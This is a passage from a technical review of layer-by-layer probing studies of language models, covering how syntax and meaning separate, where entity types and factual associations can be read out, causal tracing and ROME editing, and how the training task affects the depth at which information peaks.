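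Their own probes complicate this asymmetry. One used a linear classifier to predict the sentence's template. The other used cosine similarity to find each sentence's three nearest neighbors and measured how often they included the correct paraphrase. The table gives the best layer's score on each test, in percent, with template accuracy first.

| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
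|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 / 85 | 82 / 91 | 86 / 55 |
| Semantic centroid | 85 / 66 | 82 / 66 | 86 / 42 |
| Syntactic centroid | 10 / 90 | 1 / 92 | 1 / 64 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find in all three models. Whether it harms meaning depends on the measure. The paraphrase search only requires a sentence to be close to its own paraphrase, and removing syntax may help by making the sentence less similar to unrelated sentences with the same template. The neighbourhood measure requires nearby sentences to have paraphrases that are also near each other, and shared syntax may contribute to that. Removing the semantic centroid leaves syntax almost intact by both measures.

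Another, simpler explanation for any harm is that sentences with the same template often share some meaning. "We can barely see the stars", "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers" have the same template, and all describe a person's possible or future action on several people or things. Their average would keep that shared meaning, so removing the average would take away some meaning along with the syntax.

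### What counts as syntax here

Two sentences can have the same sequence of part-of-speech tags but different syntactic structures. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon", where "with a spoon" describes the eating, and "I liked the twist in the plot", where "in the plot" describes the twist. They checked samples from every template and found that most templates had a single structure. This makes the material consistent, but it also means the experiment cannot separate knowledge of the structure from knowledge of the tags.

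Probes on both BERT and Llama have shown that most part-of-speech tags can already be recovered from word embeddings. Joining six tokens end to end lets the measure compare them position by position, so a model that represented only each word's part of speech could score well from the first layer. The flat curve may therefore just repeat the single-word finding across six words. It gives little information about where the model works out which word attaches to which.

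Measures based on dependency links have a related problem. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that probe scores vary across grammatical relations in five models, including the decoder-only models GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B. The scores depended on the distance between the two linked words and on how varied the relation's head words were. The paper interprets this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax.

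The paraphrase curve has its own bias, because it compares only the last three words of each sentence. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these are "observe the rules", and for its paraphrase they are "followed with care". At layer 0, the vectors for these words contain nothing from the rest of the sentence, so similarity is low in the early layers partly because attention has not yet brought in the other words. This bias does not affect the drop at the last layer or the height of the central plateau.

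Gemini and ChatGPT wrote the templates, twins, paraphrases and most of the translations, and DeepSeek translated the sentences into Chinese. The researchers checked the originals for naturalness, and proficient speakers checked at least 50 translations per language. But short sentences generated for a study are probably more uniform than ordinary text, which would make the averages less noisy. The paraphrases could also share up to 65% of their words with the originals, so some of their similarity may come from vocabulary.

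He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, defined form and meaning differently. They tested form with pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and meaning with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". They trained a classifier on the last token at each layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, in English, Chinese and German, and lowered the scores wherever a classifier also succeeded on random vectors. Scores for form levelled off at earlier layers than scores for meaning, and at a higher level.

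This agrees with the order in DeepSeek-V3 and doesn't rely on templates. However, the fact that whisks add air is knowledge about the world, whereas a paraphrase test requires only the content of the sentence. "Meaning" may therefore appear later for different reasons in the two studies.

### Separate directions, shared neurons

Centroids are simple averages, and a learned transformation may separate syntax from meaning more fully. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a matrix $Q$ that rewrites a sentence vector $h$ as three blocks:

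$$Qh = [\, z_{\text{syntax}},\; z_{\text{meaning}},\; z_{\text{rest}} \,]$$

Training brought the meaning blocks of paraphrases close together, and did the same for the syntax blocks of sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. The researchers compared three kinds of matrix. The most restricted could only reorder the vector's components, or neurons, so each neuron belonged to one block. The second could rotate the vector, and the third could apply any reversible linear map within set limits.

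They then searched for the nearest sentence in each block. The syntax score is the advantage of the syntax block at finding sentences with the same template:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{syntax block}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{meaning block}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{syntax block}}}$$

The meaning score is the corresponding advantage of the meaning block at finding paraphrases. Saha and colleagues tested models from 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and report these scores for one of them:

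| Type of matrix | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering only | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Reversible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A score of 0.94 means the meaning block yielded only 6% as many template matches as the syntax block. With reordering alone, it yielded two-thirds as many. Syntax and meaning therefore use largely the same neurons but mostly different directions in the vector space.

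The separation held at every layer, although meaning peaked in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. Both results can be true because the separation score is a ratio, so it can stay high in a layer where both blocks find few paraphrases, as long as the meaning block finds more than the other. Depth may change how strongly a model represents meaning while the directions for meaning and syntax stay separate throughout.

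The matrix was trained to separate syntax from meaning, so the scores are evidence that separating directions exist, but weaker evidence of how the model organises them. Testing on a different collection of sentences from the training set gives some protection against overfitting. Saha and colleagues also acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes the meaning block's task easier. They did not test how removing a block in their language models affects the output.

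### Llama and Gemma diverge

Acevedo and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The syntactic curves were much the same as in DeepSeek-V3. The similarity between paraphrases also peaked in the inner layers of both models, but in Gemma the peak came much earlier and was followed by a dip that did not appear in the other two models.

A small study of idioms found an even larger difference between families. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) took 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". They averaged each sentence's token vectors at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B and reduced each average to 15 components. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. In Llama, accuracy rose steeply and peaked at 97.5% between layers 12 and 16, the top quarter of the model. In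 Gemma, it peaked at 85% at layer 0 and fell close to chance by the last layer.

With 40 sentences, these peaks amount to 39 and 34 correct answers. The 85% at layer 0 is also a reason to doubt the test, because an average of word embeddings contains no information about how the words combine. The classifier must have relied on differences in vocabulary between the two lists. The examples also differ in grammar, since "bite the bullet" has no subject.

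Gemma's decline may come from the choice of components. Bollepally and colleagues kept those that contributed most to the variance across sentences, but a component can vary a lot without distinguishing idioms from other sentences. In Gemma, the distance between the averages of the two groups grew until layer 25, just below the top, even though the classifier did poorly there. It then dropped sharply at the final output, possibly because of the extra rescaling after the last layer, which may also have distorted sentence similarity in T5.

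The idiom study is therefore weak evidence that Gemma loses the distinction in its deeper layers. It is a better reason not to treat Llama's profile as typical, especially as Gemma also stands out in the paraphrase results. Scott and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues which found that the best layer for separating homonyms also depends on the model family. That work covered BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in English and Chinese.

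## Where can entities and the relations between them be read out?

A language model can hold three easily confused kinds of information about "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw". The first is an entity's type, such as "Warsaw" being a location. The second is a relation stated in the text, as in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which a reader could extract without having heard of either name. The third is a relation recalled from training, as when the model is given only "Marie Curie was born in" and has to supply "Warsaw" from its weights.

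For entity types and stated relations, a probe receives the names and predicts a label. For recalled relations, researchers look for the layers where the missing word becomes predictable, or the layers the model needs to predict it. Recall can also contaminate a test of stated relations, because the probe can use a model's existing association between Curie and Warsaw whatever the sentence is about. In Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT, stated relations had a higher expected layer than entity types.

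### Entity types in decoder-only models

In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, Popovič and Färber (2024) wanted to label names while a decoder-only model is generating text. They froze seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia families and trained two probes on each, one for the type of a name and one for where it begins and ends.

The type probe takes a token's vector at one layer and predicts whether the token belongs to a name and, if so, what type of name it is. The span probe instead takes the attention weights from a later token to an earlier one in every head of every layer, which is 1,200 weights in GPT-2 XL. From these it predicts whether a name starts at the earlier token and ends just before the later one. Using attention from the token after the name works better than using attention from the name's last token, because the name could still continue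 at that point, as when "New York" is the start of "New York Film Festival".

The system then gives the whole name the type predicted for its last token, because the attention mask allows only that token's vector to reflect the whole name. Without the span probe, GPT-2 XL reached an F1 score of only 64 on the validation set of OntoNotes 5, compared with 79 for the full system. Even the last token's vector cannot reflect context that comes after the name. In "Harry Potter is a book title. The book is titled Harry Potter", the system labelled the first mention as a person and the second as a work of art.

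The table gives F1 scores for two test sets, CoNLL-2003 (four entity types) and OntoNotes 5 (a finer set of types), in that order.

| Model | Best layer for types | Types, with correct spans given | Finding and typing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 and 12 of 12 | 94.0 and 92.0 | 78.9 and 71.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 36 and 30 of 48 | 95.5 and 92.7 | 85.1 and 79.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 12 and 16 of 28 | 96.3 and 93.5 | 83.7 and 76.7 |
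| Pythia 410M | 15 and 14 of 24 | 95.0 and 92.8 | 81.7 and 76.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18 and 16 of 24 | 95.6 and 93.1 | 82.3 and 76.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 21 and 17 of 32 | 95.9 and 92.9 | 84.6 and 79.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22 and 19 of 32 | 96.4 and 93.0 | 83.9 and 78.9 |

Apart from GPT-2 small on OntoNotes, the best layers have relative depths between 0.43 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues' entity task peaked at 0.71 in BERT-large and 0.75 in BERT-base, so BERT and the decoder-only models are not far apart. The exact layers deserve little weight because GPT-2 XL's best layer differs by six between the two test sets, and Popovič and Färber chose the layer as a setting for their system, not to measure depth. They did find that early layers of GPT-2 XL were worse for entity typing.

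Even the smallest model's vectors give the right type for over 90% of names once the span is known. Finding the names is harder, and the full system scores below fine-tuned encoders, which reach 94.6 and 91.9. The span probe tends to do better on models with more attention heads, probably because it has more numbers as input. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-J only 448, which may be why GPT-2 XL scores higher despite being a quarter of the size. The number of heads cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have only 512 and 672 heads and did about as well as GPT-2 XL.

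The best type probes had 4,096 hidden units, enough to memorise that "Warsaw" is a place. GPT-2 XL's typing score fell to 61, with correct spans given, on WNUT2017, a collection of new and emerging names in user-written text. This suggests that familiar names help, though the informal writing may account for some of the drop.

### Facts that BERT's last layer misses

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) tested how well relations can be recalled from each layer of BERT, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is [MASK]". BERT's own word predictor works only on the last layer's vectors, so they trained a new predictor for each of BERT-base's 12 layers on Wikipedia text, keeping BERT frozen. They then counted how often the top prediction was correct. The largest of their four collections, T-REx, has 34,017 facts covering 41 relations.

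Accuracy rose with depth, most steeply after layer 8. The last layer was the best on average, with about 29% of T-REx facts correct, but it missed some facts that an earlier layer yielded. For "Rocky Balboa was born in", layer 10 gave "Philadelphia", which fell to rank 26 at the last layer. Of the facts that at least one layer got right, the last layer missed 18% in T-REx and about a third in the other collections. (The paper's abstract gives 17% to 60% and its introduction about 24%, so the exact share is unclear.)

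These shares probably overstate the loss. A fact counts as present if any of 12 separately trained predictors gets it right, so occasional lucky guesses add to the total. When accuracy was averaged within each relation, an intermediate layer significantly outperformed the last one for only three of the 41 T-REx relations (7%). Accuracy for "member of" fell in the last layers, while "official language of" became recoverable only in the last two.

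The steep rise after layer 8 does not show that BERT stores facts there either. The predictor reads only the vector at the blank, and BERT's upper layers are trained to turn that vector into a word. The vector for "Balboa" could contain the link to Philadelphia much earlier. BERT may also get some answers right from the form of a name. Wallat and colleagues cite Poerner and colleagues, who found that BERT tends to predict French citizenship for people with French-sounding names.

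### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examined every position in the prompt, not just the one where the answer appears. Its method, causal tracing, runs GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

In the first run, they save the vector of every token at every layer. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they put back one saved vector $h_i^l$, for token $i$ at layer $l$. The vector's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $o$:

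$$\mathrm{IE}(i, l) = P_{\text{noise, } h_i^l \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector of the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Vectors at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from them.

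In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, but restoring higher ones still did. The effect of the lower vectors therefore depends on the feed-forward steps above them. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

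*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also reports a strong attention effect at the subject's last token in the earliest layers, probably because GPT-J joins the pieces of the name there.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows that path in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and describes it in three steps, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly.

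**Facts about a subject build up at its last token.** In "Beats Music is owned by", this token is "Music". Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens (the model's own output step) to the token's vector at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring words. They measured the share of these words, excluding common ones, that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark".

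Most of this enrichment comes from the early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten consecutive of them lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. The output step is less reliable on early layers, so part of the rise could be an artefact, but Geva and colleagues point out that the share also grows in the last few layers, where the step is more reliable.

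The attention mask helps explain why the vector contains so many facts. GPT-2 XL computes the vector at "Music" without access to the later words "is owned by". The vector therefore can't be specific to a question about ownership and has to be useful for whatever might come next.

**The last position receives the relation before it receives the critical information about the subject.** Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's last token to chosen earlier tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect occurred at higher layers, in the middle to upper part of the model. The order was the same when the relation came first in the prompt.

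In the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the answer from the enriched subject vector. For 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the correct answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31% for the feed-forward outputs. Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent property, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the 68% to 30%. In 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer, a single head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45 of 48.

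Geva and colleagues assign attention a larger role than Meng and colleagues did, since some of the link between subject and answer appears to be in the attention weights. Both groups conclude that facts accumulate at the subject's last token.

### Relations as linear maps

If the subject's vector contains the answer, a simple function might be able to read it out. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by approximating everything GPT-J computes between the subject's vector $s$ at some layer and the final vector at the end of the prompt. For each relation $r$, the approximation is

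$$F_r(s) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They computed $W_r$ from GPT-J itself rather than training it as a probe. It is the model's Jacobian, a matrix showing how each component of the final vector responds to a small change in each component of $s$, averaged over eight example facts. The constant $b_r$ comes from the same examples, and $\beta$ corrects for $W_r$'s tendency to underestimate the size of the change. They then applied the map to new subjects and checked how often it predicted the same word as the full model.

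For 48% of the 47 relations, a map matched GPT-J's answers for most subjects. The match was about 84% for countries and their capitals and 93% for adjectives and their superlatives, but never above 6% for companies and their chief executives, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives. The match was worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers to be encoded linearly at a single layer.

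For "plays the sport of", the map worked from layer 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then failed abruptly. With the relation's words removed, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name, the match kept improving in the later layers. The vector at "Messi" thus seems to stop encoding the sport in the upper layers when the next word is "plays", but not when the next word is the sport itself. Word senses in Llama 2 probably fade from a word's own vector for the same reason.

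The linear maps can also recover a true fact from the subject's representation when the prompt states something false and the model repeats it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and had it complete the statement a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the representation of the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

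Later work extends the linear result. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, the matrix works nearly as well without the constant $b_r$ in GPT-J and Llama 7B. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of several models to predict the answer's output embedding from the subject's vector, and tested them on subjects absent from the training data. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, it averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These scores support the claim that answers can be recovered linearly, but because they come from the best layer, they don't show that different relations can be read out at the same depth.

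### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME, treats one feed-forward matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, and they search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer. The edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

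Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text, keeps the edit's effect on other subjects small. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but left the physicist Robert Millikan's field unchanged. Edits made at layer 18 carried over best to new wordings. Tracing had found a peak nearby, at layer 15, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation of the tracing result.

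Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, yet edits inside that range still worked on them. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

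A ceiling effect may partly explain this result, because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

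Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing addresses a different question, namely where a representation carries a fact during processing, and that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Such an override is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer could outweigh the rest. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but not that it did so before the edit. Geva and colleagues cite the discrepancy between tracing and editing as their reason for studying how a model retrieves facts, but they also conclude that both the early feed-forward layers and the attention weights store factual associations.

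### Factual recall in mT5

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the subject and the decoder produces the answer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the tracing and blocking experiments on mT5-xl, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, and on two multilingual decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM.

Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token helped in all of mT5's encoder layers, but only in the earlier layers of EuroLLM. XGLM showed no such effect even in English, so not all decoder-only models share the site that Meng and colleagues found. Extraction relied mainly on attention in English, but in most other languages XGLM and EuroLLM also used feed-forward layers.

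mT5's decoder extracts mostly through cross-attention to the encoder's output, with peaks at layers 19 and 22 of 24. These layers are at relative depths of 0.79 and 0.92 within the decoder, or 0.90 and 0.96 within the whole model.

Fierro and colleagues tested what the decoder's last vector contains before extraction by moving it from one prompt to another. If they moved the vector from "The capital of France is" to "The language spoken in Germany is" and the model answered "Berlin", the vector carried the relation but not yet a country. mT5 gave such answers when the swap took place between layers 15 and 21, so the encoder's vectors for the second prompt must have contained Germany's capital, although the prompt was about its language. This suggests that mT5's encoder gathers other facts besides the relevant one, much as GPT-2 XL does, even though it can attend to the whole question and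 so could have kept only the relevant fact.

Swaps between languages showed that in XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reaches the last position at earlier layers than the language of the answer does. In mT5, both arrive at around the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because mT5's decoder attends to the same finished encoder vectors at every layer, so the same information is available to it throughout. In a decoder-only model, the earlier tokens' vectors are still changing from layer to layer, so it matters at which layer the last position attends to them.

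### Three senses in three architectures

The table combines these results with earlier ones on BERT and on Jiang and colleagues' small summarisation models. Two cells are empty because Popovič and Färber did not test stated relations, and the work on GPT and mT5 above concerns recalled ones.

| | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type | Probes peak at relative depth 0.71 to 0.75 in BERT | Type of the next name peaks at the last layer of a small decoder; no result for T5's encoder | Best layers mostly at relative depth 0.43 to 0.75 |
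| Relation stated in the text | Gains at nearly every layer of BERT-large | – | – |
| Relation recalled from training | Answer at the blank rises steeply after layer 8 of 12 in BERT-base | Subject matters at every encoder layer of mT5; extraction peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22 of 24 | Subject matters most at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL; extraction in the upper layers |

The rows measure different things, so their depths are not directly comparable. For recalled relations, the depth also depends on which token the researcher examines. In GPT-2 XL, the subject's vector has its largest effect about a third of the way up the layers, but the answer usually reaches the last position in the upper half. BERT may work similarly, but Wallat and colleagues examined only the blank, where the answer appears in late layers.

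Filling the two empty cells would require testing the model on sentences it cannot complete from memory, such as statements about invented people and towns. With real names, a probe that links "Curie" to "Warsaw" might be detecting a fact learned in training rather than the relation stated in the sentence.

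## What decides the depth at which information peaks?

Entities are easiest to recover about 70% of the way up BERT, sentence meaning is clearest in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, and the next word's part of speech is most predictable at the top of a small decoder. Proposed causes of these differences include the training task, the output the last layers must produce, and the geometry of the vectors. The peak's depth also depends on where inside a layer researchers take the vectors.

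To isolate one of these causes, researchers have to train the same network more than once, varying only that cause. So far, they have done this only for the training task. They have changed the attention mask only together with the task, and claims about model families and geometry rely mostly on comparisons of already trained models that also differ in data, size and design.

### One network, three training tasks

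In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers, one to translate English, one to predict the next word and one to predict masked words. All three started from the same weights and read the same English sentences, 5.8 million of them in the main experiment.

To measure how much information about the input token each layer keeps, the researchers collected vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped them into 10,000 clusters. They then computed the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its token. The clusters have to be coarse because exact vectors would give about the same result at every layer.

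| Training task | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Translation (encoder) | Falls slightly |
| Next word | Falls steeply |
| Masked word | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

Voita and colleagues think that in the masked-word version, the vector regains information about its token from other positions. The token's identity may instead have stayed in the vector throughout and only become prominent enough again to affect the clusters. A second test gave the same curves. It measured how many of the vectors nearest to one for a word such as "is" also belonged to "is" rather than to a similar word such as "are" or "was".

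The three versions differed from one another far more than versions trained on the same task from different random starting weights did. The translation and masked-word versions were the most alike. Both can attend to the whole sentence, and both have to preserve or restore the current word, so the experiment can't show whether the next-word version differs because of its task or its mask. The difference between the translation and masked-word versions is a cleaner result because the mask can't explain it. It also fits the recurrent networks that Blevins and colleagues studied, where information about constituents peaked at a higher layer in the translation model than in the language model.

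### Why the last layers lose general information

In the lower and middle layers, a token's vector helps form the prediction at its own position and is also available to other tokens through attention. After the last layer, it is used only for the prediction. Training therefore gives the model no reason to keep the depth of a parse tree or an earlier pronoun's antecedent in the final vector unless it helps to predict the word.

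The information in a word's final vector depends on which word the model has to predict from it. BERT predicts the word at the same position, so it uses the vector at "born" to predict "born", and word identity and the information that goes with it can return in the top layers. GPT-2 predicts the next word, so in the phrase "born in" it uses the vector at "born" to predict "in", and much of what that vector held about "born" is no longer useful.

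Voita and colleagues showed this with supertags, grammatical labels for what a word combines with on each side. The supertag of "chased", for example, specifies a subject on the left and an object on the right. In the next-word version, information about the left half of the tag built up in the lower layers and then faded, while information about the right half grew. In the masked-word version, the whole tag became less prominent in the upper layers. In a next-word model, a probe for the current word's syntax should therefore peak below the top layer, while a probe for what comes next should do best at the top. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern for word senses, with information about a word's sense fading from its own vector but growing clearer in the vector of the token before it.

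### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

If producing a word drives general information out of the last layers, a model with a different kind of output should keep more of that information there. One such model is ELECTRA, which is trained to judge whether each word in a text is the original, after a small helper network has filled blanks with plausible words. XLNet does predict words, but in a random order, each from the words earlier in that order. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) compared the 12-layer versions of ELECTRA and XLNet with BERT-base in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*.

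They first argued against using mixing weights for this comparison, because a layer's contribution to the probe depends on its weight times the length of its vectors:

$$s_\ell \,\lVert h^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

Suppose two layers are equally useful, but the vectors have length 1 at layer 0 and 10 at layer 1. To draw on both equally, the probe needs a weight of 10/11 on layer 0 and 1/11 on layer 1. The centre of gravity is then 0.09, although it would be 0.5 if the vectors had the same length.

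Something similar happens in XLNet, whose word embeddings are far shorter than the vectors of its later layers. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues think the large weight only compensates for the short vectors. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, so the 2019 BERT results are less vulnerable to this problem, though even small differences in length could shift them somewhat. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them would remove the problem.

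Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately with minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to send the labels. They divided the cost of sending $N$ labels from $K$ classes without any model by the cost with the probe:

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L^{\text{online}}}$$

A compression $c$ of 1 means the vectors don't help, and a compression of 10 means the message shrinks to a tenth of its length.

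| Task | Measure | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | Best layer | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| | Compression there | 16.9 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| | Compression at layer 12 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| Semantic roles | Best layer | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| | Compression there | 13.9 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| | Compression at layer 12 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Coreference | Best layer | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| | Compression there | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
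| | Compression at layer 12 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. The claim about XLNet is well supported. Even for coreference, where XLNet peaks at layer 9, compression at layer 4 is already within 3% of its maximum. The claim about ELECTRA clearly holds for coreference, but ELECTRA peaks at the same layer as BERT for semantic roles and three layers earlier for entity types.

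Their summary measure makes the models look more alike than the peaks do, because it averages the layer numbers, weighted by compression, and such averages always land near the middle of the stack. For coreference, the averages are 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.8 for ELECTRA. For entity types, they are 6.0, 6.5 and 6.4, so this measure also places ELECTRA no deeper than BERT.

The proposed explanation is that recovering the input words is a surface task, while spotting a replaced word depends more on context. This would account for the strong performance of ELECTRA's upper layers on coreference. But XLNet loses about 30% to 37% of its best compression by the last layer, compared with 7% to 18% for BERT, even though both models are trained to recover words. Something else must contribute, possibly XLNet's different architecture or its more compute-intensive training procedure.

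Fayyaz and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the output task by fine-tuning each model on MNLI, which requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then probing it again. At XLNet's last layer, compression for entity types fell from 10.8 to 5.4, while at layer 4 it rose slightly, from 15.5 to 15.8. BERT and ELECTRA changed less, but they also lost the most in their top layers. Because each model was compared with itself before fine-tuning, the new task, or at least the additional training, must have caused the loss.

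In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed an image transformer before and after fine-tuning it to classify new kinds of pictures. Before fine-tuning, probes on intermediate layers were the most accurate on pictures that differed strongly from the training images. Afterwards, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The last layer seems to be best for the task a network has learned to perform, which may also be why Alain and Bengio's probes on an image classifier kept improving with depth.

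### Training tasks that have little to do with language

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, tested how much linguistic information depends on a sensible training task. They trained five BERT-base models from scratch on the same text for the same number of steps, each on a different task. The first model predicted masked words, the second detected shuffled or replaced words, and the third predicted a masked word's first character. The fourth predicted the remainder when the sum of a masked word's character codes is divided by five. The fifth predicted random labels.

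They probed the start token at every layer with nine of the sentence-level tests that Jawahar and colleagues used. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy at its best layer, with Jawahar and colleagues' untrained BERT for comparison.

| Training task | Top-level constituents | Swapped neighbours | Number of the subject | Replaced noun or verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | 76.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 |
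| Shuffled or replaced words | 83.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| First character | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 |
| Character-code number | 81.4 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 |
| Random labels | 71.4 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| None | 55.2 | 50.1 | 67.4 | 50.6 |

Although the character-code number is meaningless to a person, the model trained to predict it matched or beat the masked-word model on two of these four tests. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training text and model size matter more than the task. But the task is less unnatural than it looks, because the number depends on which word is missing, so a model that uses grammar to narrow down the word will also predict the number better. The model does seem to learn less about meaning from this task, since its accuracy on replaced words falls almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

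The results for random labels are harder to explain, because nothing in the text predicts the labels. The model trained on them still beat the untrained one by 7 to 19 points on the first three tests. A smaller, eight-layer model trained on random labels scored slightly higher on the number of the object than one trained on masked words (85.7% against 83.7%). Alajrami and Aletras think that models mainly learn which words occur together, whatever task they are trained on.

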